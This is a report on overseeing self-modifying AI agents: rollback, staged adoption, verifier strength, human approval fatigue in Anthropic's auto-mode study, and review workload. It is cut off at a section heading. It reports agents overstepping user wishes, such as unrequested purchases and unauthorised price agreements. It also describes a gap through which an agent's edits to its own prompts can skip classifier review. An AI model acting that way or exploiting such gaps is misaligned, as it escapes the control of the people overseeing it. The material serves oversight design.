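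Hope's operators could freeze a copy of the agent every month and run the same tasks on each copy. With 445 trials, as in the Terminal-Bench run, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a drop between two months would have to be nearly five points to be clearly more than chance. Each copy should include the agent's memory, which had grown to 227 megabytes, because an agent with empty memory files may behave differently from the one people talk to.

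Monthly tests should check whether the agent still refuses dangerous requests, as well as how skilled it is. *Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* summarizes a study by Huang and colleagues in which experience from harmless tasks made self-evolving agents less likely to refuse them. An owner who tracked only completed tasks could mistake this change for progress.

Even a rising score would not prove that the self-edits helped, because an agent can also improve when its operator moves it to a newer model. Separating the two effects would require a second copy of Hope that received the same models but stopped editing itself in February. Razzhigaev and colleagues followed only one lineage, so they have no such comparison.

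## Rollback: what can be undone after a self-edit goes live

Human and automatic gates both let some faulty edits through, so a company also needs a way to undo edits already in use. Restoring an old file is usually easy. It is harder to reverse what the agent did while the edit was live, or to remove an edit that later edits depend on.

### Uniphore's rule for changes without human approval

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a platform from the software company Uniphore that hosts AI agents and improves them automatically. The platform reads the records of an agent's work, classifies the failures, and drafts a change to the prompt, a tool definition, a skill or the model's weights. For example, if an airline's agent cancels bookings without asking customers, the platform might add "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's prompt. A verifier, which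 can be a program or a language model acting as a judge, then assesses the new version.

The change can go live without a person's approval only if it meets two conditions:

- The platform has kept the old version, so undoing the change only means writing that version back.
- Someone has measured the verifier's strength, and it reaches a set minimum.

If a self-edit fails either condition, the platform holds it for a person to review and records which condition it failed. Edits to prompts, tools and skills can meet both conditions. Weight updates need human approval even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the type of judge that verifies them can fail without anyone noticing.

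Wang and Qi argue that a good verifier and a saved copy cannot replace each other. Even a good verifier makes mistakes, and without a saved copy those could be permanent. With a saved copy but a poor verifier, the platform would keep installing and removing bad changes.

### Verifier strength, restoration fidelity and blast radius

Verifier strength is the correlation between the verifier's pass-or-fail verdicts and those of a trusted reference, such as a program that checks whether the customer database ended up in the right state. Let a be the number of sound conversations the verifier passes, b the faulty ones it passes, c the sound ones it fails, and d the faulty ones it fails. Then

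strength = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d)).

A strength of 1 means perfect agreement, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Suppose the online shop has 100 graded conversations, of which 90 are sound. A verifier that passes all of them agrees with the reference 90% of the time, but its strength is 0. Another verifier passes 84 of the sound conversations and 2 of the 10 faulty ones. It agrees with the reference only slightly more often, 92% of the time, but its strength is about 0.63.

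Restoration fidelity is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the rollback as before the change. If the shop restores its old refund rule and 19 of 20 test conversations end as they did before the change, fidelity is 95%.

Blast radius is the share of test tasks whose outcome differs while the change is live. If 12 of 50 conversations end differently, it is 24%. But agents vary from run to run even without an edit, so this figure should be compared with the difference between two runs of the unchanged agent. If 4 of the 50 outcomes differ between those two runs, the edit accounts for only about 16 of the 24 percentage points. Blast radius counts improvements as well as failures, so it doesn't measure how much harm a change does.

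### A judge with a constant score

Wang and Qi first examined a judge on Uniphore's own platform that scores the diversity of training data before a weight update. The judge should give a lower score when one task supplies most of the examples. They tested four levels of this imbalance with different models, prompts and datasets. In 9 of 37 configurations, the judge gave the same score at all four levels without reporting an error. With the production prompt and data from three tasks, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, and it returned the same score when the researchers removed all information about imbalance from the prompt.

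All nine failures involved the smallest of the three judge models. That model handled 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't prove the model caused the failures. But both larger models responded to the imbalance when given identical inputs.

A company can find this fault with little effort by removing the property that a judge should assess and checking whether the score changes. Wang and Qi recommend repeating the test after any change of model, prompt or request format. They also improved the prompt by setting a maximum score of 0.10 for data in which one task supplied more than half the examples. The judge's scores stayed within that limit in all 30 runs, whereas with the original wording it never scored such data that low. These results concern training data, so they don't show how often judges of prompt edits fail in the same way.

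A second judge, which assessed conversations, did better. Wang and Qi tested it on 80 conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its strength was 0.70, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.36 to 1.00) because the conversations covered only 20 tasks.

Wang and Qi also tested whether weaker verifiers choose worse changes, by reversing some of the reference's verdicts at random. A verifier with almost no strength chose changes that scored 6.7 percentage points lower than those a perfect verifier chose. The link between strength and quality was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and they estimate that confirming it would take about 220 held-out tasks instead of 20. A company therefore can't use these data to decide what minimum strength to require.

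### Saved copies and regenerated undos

Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its normal behaviour, as expected, since the restored prompt is identical to the original. Fidelity on the 20 test tasks was 95%, the same as for an unchanged agent run twice.

Wang and Qi then hid the old prompt and had software write an undo, as a platform might have to if it overwrote a model's weights without keeping a copy. The three undos had fidelities of 75%, 83% and 90% on 30 tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent, and the verifier rejected all three. On a live platform, those rejections could have left the unwanted change running while the software looked for an acceptable undo. But the three undos were close rewrites of one another, so they provide little evidence about regenerated undos in general.

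While they were live, three changes that the verifier had approved altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Of the 38 outcomes that differed, 20 went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success. A manager watching only the average success rate would have seen almost no change. Restoring the old prompt would not help a customer whose booking the agent had already mishandled.

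These experiments tested only prompt edits, and only on a benchmark. Wang and Qi's conclusions about tools, skills and weights follow from their definitions, not from tests.

### Separate rollback of code, memory and environment

A prompt edit is easy to undo because one file contains the whole change. Exo's agents can also change their code, memory and working files, so Krentsel and colleagues built three separate kinds of rollback:

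- Code rollback restores an earlier version of the harness.
- State rollback recovers earlier versions of memory and other stored items, or starts a new branch from an earlier point in the agent's history.
- Environment rollback restores a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works.

The shop could therefore restore its old refund code and keep the week's notes on customers. But the old code may not work properly with the newer notes. If a note in memory tells the agent to accept customers' own delivery dates, the agent might keep doing so under the old code. Restoring the old memory as well would remove that note, but also any new addresses that customers had supplied. The protected execution history remains intact after every rollback.

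An old code version must pass Exo's gate again before it takes effect. A stricter gate than the default build check, such as the model judge that Krentsel and colleagues suggest for the future, could wrongly reject a sound version and block the rollback. Ouroboros avoids this problem by restoring reviewed versions without reviewing them again.

Krentsel and colleagues list other limits. An agent that has stopped responding cannot request its own rollback, so something outside it must have the authority to stop it and start a fallback. Some sandbox snapshots don't save the memory of running programs. None of the three rollbacks reverses effects outside the system, such as a payment.

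### A short frozen period for each edit

Companies can limit such effects by exposing fewer customers to an edit at first. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes releasing self-edits in four stages:

1. The agent proposes a new version, and software freezes it as a candidate.
2. Software audits the candidate on fresh tasks. It must clearly improve on at least one goal, lose no more than a set amount on any protected ability, and pass every mandatory check, such as limits on tool permissions.
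3. The candidate serves a small share of traffic, with fixed conditions for stopping the trial and someone authorised to stop it.
4. If the trial goes well, the company commits to the candidate, which replaces the current version.

The candidate cannot edit itself during the trial, because the results would then come from a different version than the one that passed the audit. Because it stays frozen for those few days, a manager can review it like any other release, and online self-modification becomes a series of short releases. If the agent proposes an edit every night and each trial lasts three days, the shop must either queue the proposals or combine several into one candidate.

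If the shop has n conversations a day and sends a share f of them to the candidate for d days, the trial covers

n × f × d

conversations. With 500 conversations a day, a 5% share and three days, that is 75, compared with 4,000 for a rule in full use over AllPath's eight-day lag.

But a small trial can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in 1% of conversations, a trial of 75 conversations has about a 47% chance (0.99⁷⁵) of missing it. Lonkar suggests that a shadow test or human approval may be better than a live trial for agents that can change records or trigger outside actions. In a shadow test, the shop could run the candidate on copies of real conversations without letting it pay anyone.

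The audit compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, so small losses cannot build up from edit to edit as they did in HarnessX. If the audit allows a loss of ε against the reference, and the company replaces the reference K times with a loss of up to ρ each time, the total loss is at most

ε + K × ρ.

If each allowance is one percentage point and there are two replacements, the limit is three points, however many edits the agent makes. The limit applies only to the abilities the company measures, and it is only as reliable as the tests.

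For that reliability, Lonkar's conservative formula requires 84,564 observations per metric to audit the first candidate when its true effect is ten points above the pass mark, and 158,247 for the tenth. The shop would need almost six months of conversations for the first audit alone. It could use simulated customers or accept weaker guarantees, but it could hardly audit nightly edits to this standard.

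Lonkar has tested the method only in a statistical simulation. A gate that used an over-optimistic judge's scores without correction accepted at least one harmful edit in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidate edits. Lonkar's gate, which corrects the judge's scores by comparing them with a trusted reference on a separate sample, accepted no harmful edits. When the separate sample was unrepresentative, Lonkar's gate accepted a harmful edit in every series.

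### Undoing a refund rule after the money has gone

Suppose the support agent's rule about accepting customers' own delivery dates stays live for eight days. The agent pays 200 refunds under it, averaging $40, and 80 of them fall outside the 30-day limit. Restoring the old rule takes minutes, but the shop has already paid $3,200 it did not owe.

The shop first has to find the 200 refunds. If it stored the version of the refund rule with each payment, one search finds them all. Otherwise staff have to read the conversations. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a system can trace such decisions later only if it records the necessary link when it acts. The survey also calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers.

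They then have to check the carrier's records to work out which refunds were not due. At 15 minutes per refund, this takes 50 hours and costs $1,500 at $30 an hour. If the shop asks the 80 customers for the money and half of them return it, it recovers $1,600. The shop makes a net gain of $100 and annoys 80 customers, many of whom gave an honest date. A manager could sensibly restore the rule and accept the loss.

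*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how well they can be undone. A private file can be restored exactly. A wrong refund is at best compensable, meaning that a further action can produce an acceptable result at a known and limited cost. The email confirming the refund is irreversible because the customer has received it.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt can't avoid the cost of compensation once the agent has acted. A company can reduce that cost only by changing the tools or postponing the steps it can't reverse. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system where several agents work at once, and payments and outside emails are held back until agents with priority have finished. The shop could wait a day before paying each refund. But if it takes eight days to notice the bad rule, the delay would stop only about 25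 of the 200 payments, and every honest customer would wait a day longer.

The agent may be a poor choice to make the repair. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed after carrying out some of its actions. They estimate that 24.6% of these failures led to a harmful recovery, and two-thirds of those recoveries repeated an action. If the support agent crashed after correcting 12 of 30 accounts, it might start over and correct those 12 again. Giving each correction a unique number lets the payment system reject repeats.

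### Removing one edit when later edits depend on it

The shop may also want to remove one bad edit and keep the good ones that followed. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to do this with text files. Restoring the old file erased all later work. A stricter method restores the file only if nobody has changed it since, so it left everything in place for a person to sort out. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept later changes in other paragraphs, but left the decision to a person when a later change affected the same line.

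A merge can succeed and still leave a broken agent, because merging compares text, not meaning. The support agent's three edits concern different instructions and tools, so software could remove any of them without a conflict, but the results would be very different depending on which one it removed.

| Edits undone | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Monday's (count from delivery) | Has a limit that runs from the order and an exception about delivery dates |
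| Tuesday's (accept the customer's date) | Has to count from delivery but cannot find out the date |
| Wednesday's (remove the lookup) | Uses tracking records again, and the customer's date only when there is none |
| All three | Counts from the order, so complaints about late parcels return |

Undoing Wednesday's edit is the best of these choices, even though Tuesday's edit seems to have caused the bad refunds. Three edits give seven possible combinations to undo, and 20 give more than a million, so nobody can test them all.

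A practical shortcut is to undo one change at a time and rerun the cases that failed. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) used this approach on updates to a personal assistant's prompt. After an edit that encouraged the assistant to act more independently, tests with Qwen3-14B found violations, such as agreeing to a price without the owner's permission, in 82.2% of runs on one group of cases. Undoing the edit reduced this to 33.7%, close to the original 29.9%. Adding a corrective instruction instead left it at 77.1%. The number of runs differed between stages, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The edit was also a single block of text, so this result doesn't show that the method can separate several edits that interact.

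Information that a person deletes from an agent's memory can reappear. In another test, *Safe Personal RSI* deleted an entry about a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory. After 11 idle minutes, the memory again contained an entry about the itinerary, probably because background software had extracted the information from the conversation history. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking summaries, caches and skills after a deletion, as well as the deleted record.

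*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that traces a faulty memory to the later memories and actions that used it. The software removes those that nothing else supports and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer. On 150 test cases, it corrected the immediate answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model directed the repair. But the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases with the software, compared with 12.1% with the language model. The method requires that someone has already identified the faulty memory and that a log records which memories each step used.

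### Returning to the previous frozen release

With frozen releases, the shop restores the whole previous release, which has already passed a full review and served customers for months. It has no later self-edits to sort through, but it loses every improvement in the new release along with the fault.

An agent that edits itself can also return to a complete earlier version. If the shop notices a bad edit after eight nights, rolling back removes that edit and the seven that followed, but the shop can retest those seven and restore them one by one. Choosing which version to return to is harder. After a month of nightly edits the shop has 30 versions, and its manager may not have read any of them in full. Lonkar proposes naming one carefully tested version as the reference, which gives a self-modifying agent a fallback much like a previous release.

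Freezing an agent doesn't reduce the cost of its mistakes. A frozen release with the same refund rule would pay the same refunds until someone noticed, and it would usually serve every customer from the first day unless the shop ran a limited trial.

The old release may also have stopped working. The carrier may have changed its tracking codes, the supplier may have withdrawn the model, or the newer release may have saved its memory in a format the old code cannot read. Lonkar recommends storing the tool versions, settings and conversion steps with each earlier version, and testing the recovery procedure before anyone needs it.

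## Anthropic's study of 1,053 people approving an agent's commands

When a reviewer stops a bad self-edit, nobody has to roll it back. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some evidence of how often people stop an agent's bad proposals, although the proposals are commands, not self-edits. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier (here a language model that judges whether an action is too risky) decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

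### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

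The participants stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counts the cases in which the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it stopped (15%), perhaps because the signs of danger that were obvious to the testers were also the ones the classifier could detect. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

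The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts pay less attention to each one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause such fatigue on purpose.

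However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the command appeared.

Because each tester reviewed only one command, the overall rate could also mean that every tester has about a one-in-seven chance of noticing a dangerous command, or that one tester in seven notices nearly all of them. If the second is true, a company could greatly improve its reviews by testing its reviewers and choosing the best.

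The experiment's published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's score. But that earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

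### What a 97% approval rate measures

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the August article; the earlier article gave 93%. Both figures cover all prompts, most of them probably harmless, while the testers' 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands they caught. As with AllPath's operator, a high approval rate doesn't show how many bad proposals get through, which is why the experiment needed planted commands. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a user who stops all the dangerous commands and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of prompts, and so does a user who stops none of the dangerous commands and 3% of the harmless ones.

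The 97% also leaves out commands that users no longer review. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Some of these choices are probably a response to fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used an "Always Allow" button just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses from software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

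Fewer manual approvals don't always mean less supervision. The Decoder reports that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, but interrupt it in about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every command. This approach could work for a self-editing agent only if its mistakes are visible soon after an edit.

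### Approval of code changes over time

Outside Anthropic, the evidence closest to self-edits comes from people who review agents' changes to code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI agents to open-source projects. They divided the 11,429 reviews into an early and a late period for each person.

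The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early period to 36.8% in the late one. With reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. The approval rates are much lower than Claude Code's 97%, but they are hard to compare with it because a reviewer of a pull request can comment without approving or rejecting it.

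Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have been right to approve more. Either explanation could account for the drop in comments, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

Other experiments show that people can detect far more than 13.6% of bad proposals. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

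| Display | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

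The gap between the last two displays could be due to chance, but the volunteers clearly benefited from seeing more than a short description. By contrast, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy barely changed.

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually stopped 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

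In both experiments, reviewing was the main task and bad proposals were common, but Anthropic's testers had coding to finish and saw only one dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. A manager who reviews self-edits between other duties may therefore perform more like Anthropic's testers than like the volunteers in the two experiments.

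### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If so, companies should ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. The online shop's manager could review a week of the support agent's changes together, with an explanation of their purpose, instead of answering a prompt for each one.

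But a plan can attract more objections simply because it contains more decisions. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step, and her objections are independent, she will reject a plan of 16 steps with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

She would then reject 39% of plans while examining each step no more closely than a single command.

Rejecting a plan can also be a normal part of writing it. *Choose a permission mode*, a copy of Claude Code's documentation, shows that users can refine a plan with follow-up questions and can choose "keep planning" when the agent presents it. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 39% includes users who made that choice. Users can also turn on planning themselves, and may do so mostly for difficult tasks or when they already intend to check the agent's approach.

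*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and diffs as the most informative things agents show for approval, and single-line commands as the least. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Showing users what a command would do might therefore improve their decisions even if the number of prompts stayed the same.

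Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts alone may not help people stop unwanted actions. One group first set rules for whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never act on four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions the group stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. Most of the rules were to ask first, and participants then approved 67% of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The prompts concerned single actions, so the result doesn't show how people would handle larger decisions.

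*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action. The shop's manager might approve a plan to "speed up replies" without learning that it removes the tracking lookup. Waiting to review until all the work is finished can also take longer. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants completed tasks 13.54% faster when they could confirm the agent's work at intermediate points, and 81% preferred this to confirming only at the end. That experiment supports reviewing in moderate batches to save time, but it doesn't establish that reviewers would catch more harmful changes that way.

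Anthropic's figures show that people object to plans more often than to single prompts, but not whether reviewing plans helps them catch more faults. To test this directly, researchers could plant the same fault in a plan for some reviewers and in a single prompt for others.

### Whether the figures apply to self-edits

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a product change, so it had an interest in a low human catch rate. The article calls the participants "professional testers", while the caption of its chart, as Willison (2026) reproduces it, calls them "paid developers". This matters because people with little programming experience may not recognise a dangerous command. Willison, who writes about AI on his blog, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's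 claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic's data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

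The 13.6% figure would be too low for self-edits, for several reasons. The testers had no stake in the code, while the shop's manager would have to answer for bad refunds. She would also see perhaps one edit a night, so the early-session rate of 17% is a better starting point for her than the 5% after 50 prompts. And people who approve commands without a close look may still read diffs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers.

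Other features of the study would make 13.6% too high an estimate. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas each of the support agent's three refund edits looked sensible. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A dangerous command is also visible in the prompt itself, while the harm from a self-edit may depend on earlier edits. When a violation depended on several steps, Hossain's volunteers did no better with the display that spelled out consequences than with the log. The testers may also have been more careful than they would be at work because they knew someone was evaluating them.

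Planting only one command could have biased the 13.6% rate in either direction. If faulty self-edits are common, as they were among the rules tested in the Self-Healing Harness, a reviewer will see them often enough to stay alert. If they appear less than once in a session of prompts, she may do worse than the testers. The manager would probably beat 13.6% on an obvious fault in an agent she knows well, but she could do worse on an edit like Wednesday's, which is harmful only because of Tuesday's.

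The classifier's 89% is probably too high for self-edits. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a reworded refund rule is none of these. Its default rules do cover changes to the agent's own permission settings. But in its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic said that edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier because users can review them later through version control. An agent that keeps its prompts and rules in that folder could therefore change them without approval from the classifier or a person. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it concedes in the earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

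## How review hours and missed edits grow with the number of edits

An agent can produce edits faster than a person can read them. Software companies already have this problem with code that developers write using AI tools, and one company's records show how review changed.

### Twice the output per developer, with too few reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

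The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled and the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many went unreviewed. The number with a commented review grew about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21 / 39), only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

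A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong, so silent approvals don't prove carelessness. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones also declined slightly. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, and they studied only one company, which had unusually good access to AI tools.

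Open-source projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading AI projects as output grew. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Self-edits may need review even more, because a developer has usually at least asked for a pull request, while the reviewer of a self-edit may be the first person to see it.

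### How fast people can read code

One of the largest studies of how fast people review code ended in May 2006. According to CM Crossroads, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reports that they got the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less, and that their reviews became much less effective after about an hour.

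Reviewers who read faster find fewer errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when reading 150 lines an hour and in 0.8% when reading 750. In *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues reading a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed may explain only part of that gap, because people also tend to overlook their own mistakes.

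Many people read faster than 300 lines an hour. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments. A speed of 300 is a reasonable assumption for a careful reader, but none of these studies tested it on an agent's self-edits, which can be prose as well as code.

### An illustrative model of review hours

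The model below is illustrative, and most of its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a frozen agent is 2,000 lines long and the manager reads 300 lines an hour. She needs 2,000 / 300 ≈ 6.7 hours to read all of it.

Suppose instead that she reads every self-edit separately. Each is 30 lines long, and she spends another 10 minutes looking up what the edit refers to. For 56 edits, the number that AllPath's trading agent made in five weeks without human approval, she needs

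56 × (30 / 300 + 10 / 60) = 14.9 hours.

That is 16 minutes per edit, most of it spent on context. Let A be the length of the agent in lines, ℓ the length of an edit, v the reading speed in lines per hour, and c the hours of context per edit. The two methods take equally long when the number of edits is

n = A / (ℓ + v × c) = 2,000 / (30 + 50) = 25.

Freezing the agent therefore saves reading time only if each release combines more than 25 edits. AllPath's agent made about 11 a week. If the manager froze an agent like this every week and read it in full each time, the five readings would take 33 hours, more than twice as long as reading the 56 edits separately.

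The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 67 edits with no time for context, and 15 with 20 minutes per edit. It also rises with the length of the agent's code. For Hope, the Ouroboros agent with 175,755 lines of code, it would be about 2,200 edits, which Hope would take almost 11 months to make. Reading the edits to an agent that large takes much less time than rereading all its code, but the reviewer may then never have read most of the program that the edits affect.

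Longer edits take more time to review, which favours the frozen version. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The 56 edits would take 20.7 hours to review at 61 lines each.

### One combined diff a week

The manager can also compare each Friday's version with the previous Friday's and read only the difference. If the agent has rewritten the same rule three times, this combined diff shows only the final wording.

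Suppose a week's 11 edits, about 330 lines, combine into a 200-line diff on four topics. The manager needs 80 minutes a week to review it, including 10 minutes of context for each topic.

| What the manager reads over five weeks | Hours |
|---|---|
| One frozen version, at the end | 6.7 |
| Five combined weekly diffs | 6.7 |
| One full version and five combined diffs | 13.3 |
| 56 separate diffs | 14.9 |
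| Five full versions | 33.3 |

On these assumptions, she can read the whole agent once and still follow every week's changes in less time than she would need to read each diff separately.

The saving depends on how often the agent revises the same passages. Zhang reports 56 changes, each of which rewrote the thesis of one of 20 strategy files. Combining the edits from all five weeks would therefore reduce an average of nearly three rewrites per file to one diff. Combining a single week's edits would save less, since 11 edits spread at random over 20 files would affect about nine of them. If no edits overlapped, the combined diffs would take as long to review as the separate ones.

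A combined diff also leaves out edits that the agent has since reversed. If the support agent adds a bad refund rule on Monday and deletes it on Thursday, Friday's diff won't contain it, although customers received refunds under it for three days. The manager would have to find it in the change log.

### Why 56 edits form 1,540 pairs

Any two edits might interact, and 56 edits form 56 × 55 / 2 = 1,540 pairs. Separate diffs never show both edits of a pair, so a reviewer can miss an interaction like the one in *HarnessX*, where the reminders passed one by one but lowered compliance together. Checking every pair for one minute each would take about 26 hours, almost four times as long as reading the whole agent.

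Combined weekly diffs are of limited help because they show two edits together only if both were made in the same week, which is true of fewer than a fifth of the 1,540 pairs. A full reading is the only method in the table that shows the manager all the surviving edits at once, though she can still fail to notice that a tool has been removed.

Most pairs of edits are probably harmless. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports how often pending changes to Uber's apps conflicted when they touched the same parts of the code. A conflict meant that the newest change worked alone but failed when combined with the earlier ones. The chance of a conflict was 5% with two changes and 40% with 16. If the sixteenth change had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with each of the other 15, the chance would have been 54%, so counting pairs somewhat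 overstates the risk. These rates cover only failures that automated builds and tests could detect, and the rates for self-edits may be very different.

Uber's system tests pending changes in combination. Covering every possible outcome for n changes takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 builds, so the system runs only those it is most likely to need (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *CI at Scale*). An agent that adopts one edit at a time needs far fewer tests, because software can test each edit on top of those already in place.

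Software can also pick out pairs for a person to read. *ConE* (2021) describes a Microsoft tool that looks for overlaps between pull requests open at the same time. The tool examined 26,000 pull requests and made 775 recommendations. If AllPath's 56 changes were spread evenly over the 20 files, 52 pairs would share a file, and the manager could check them in under an hour. But checking only pairs that share a file could miss the support agent's worst pair, because the exception for customers' own dates and the list of tools might be in different files.

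### The chance of missing a harmful edit
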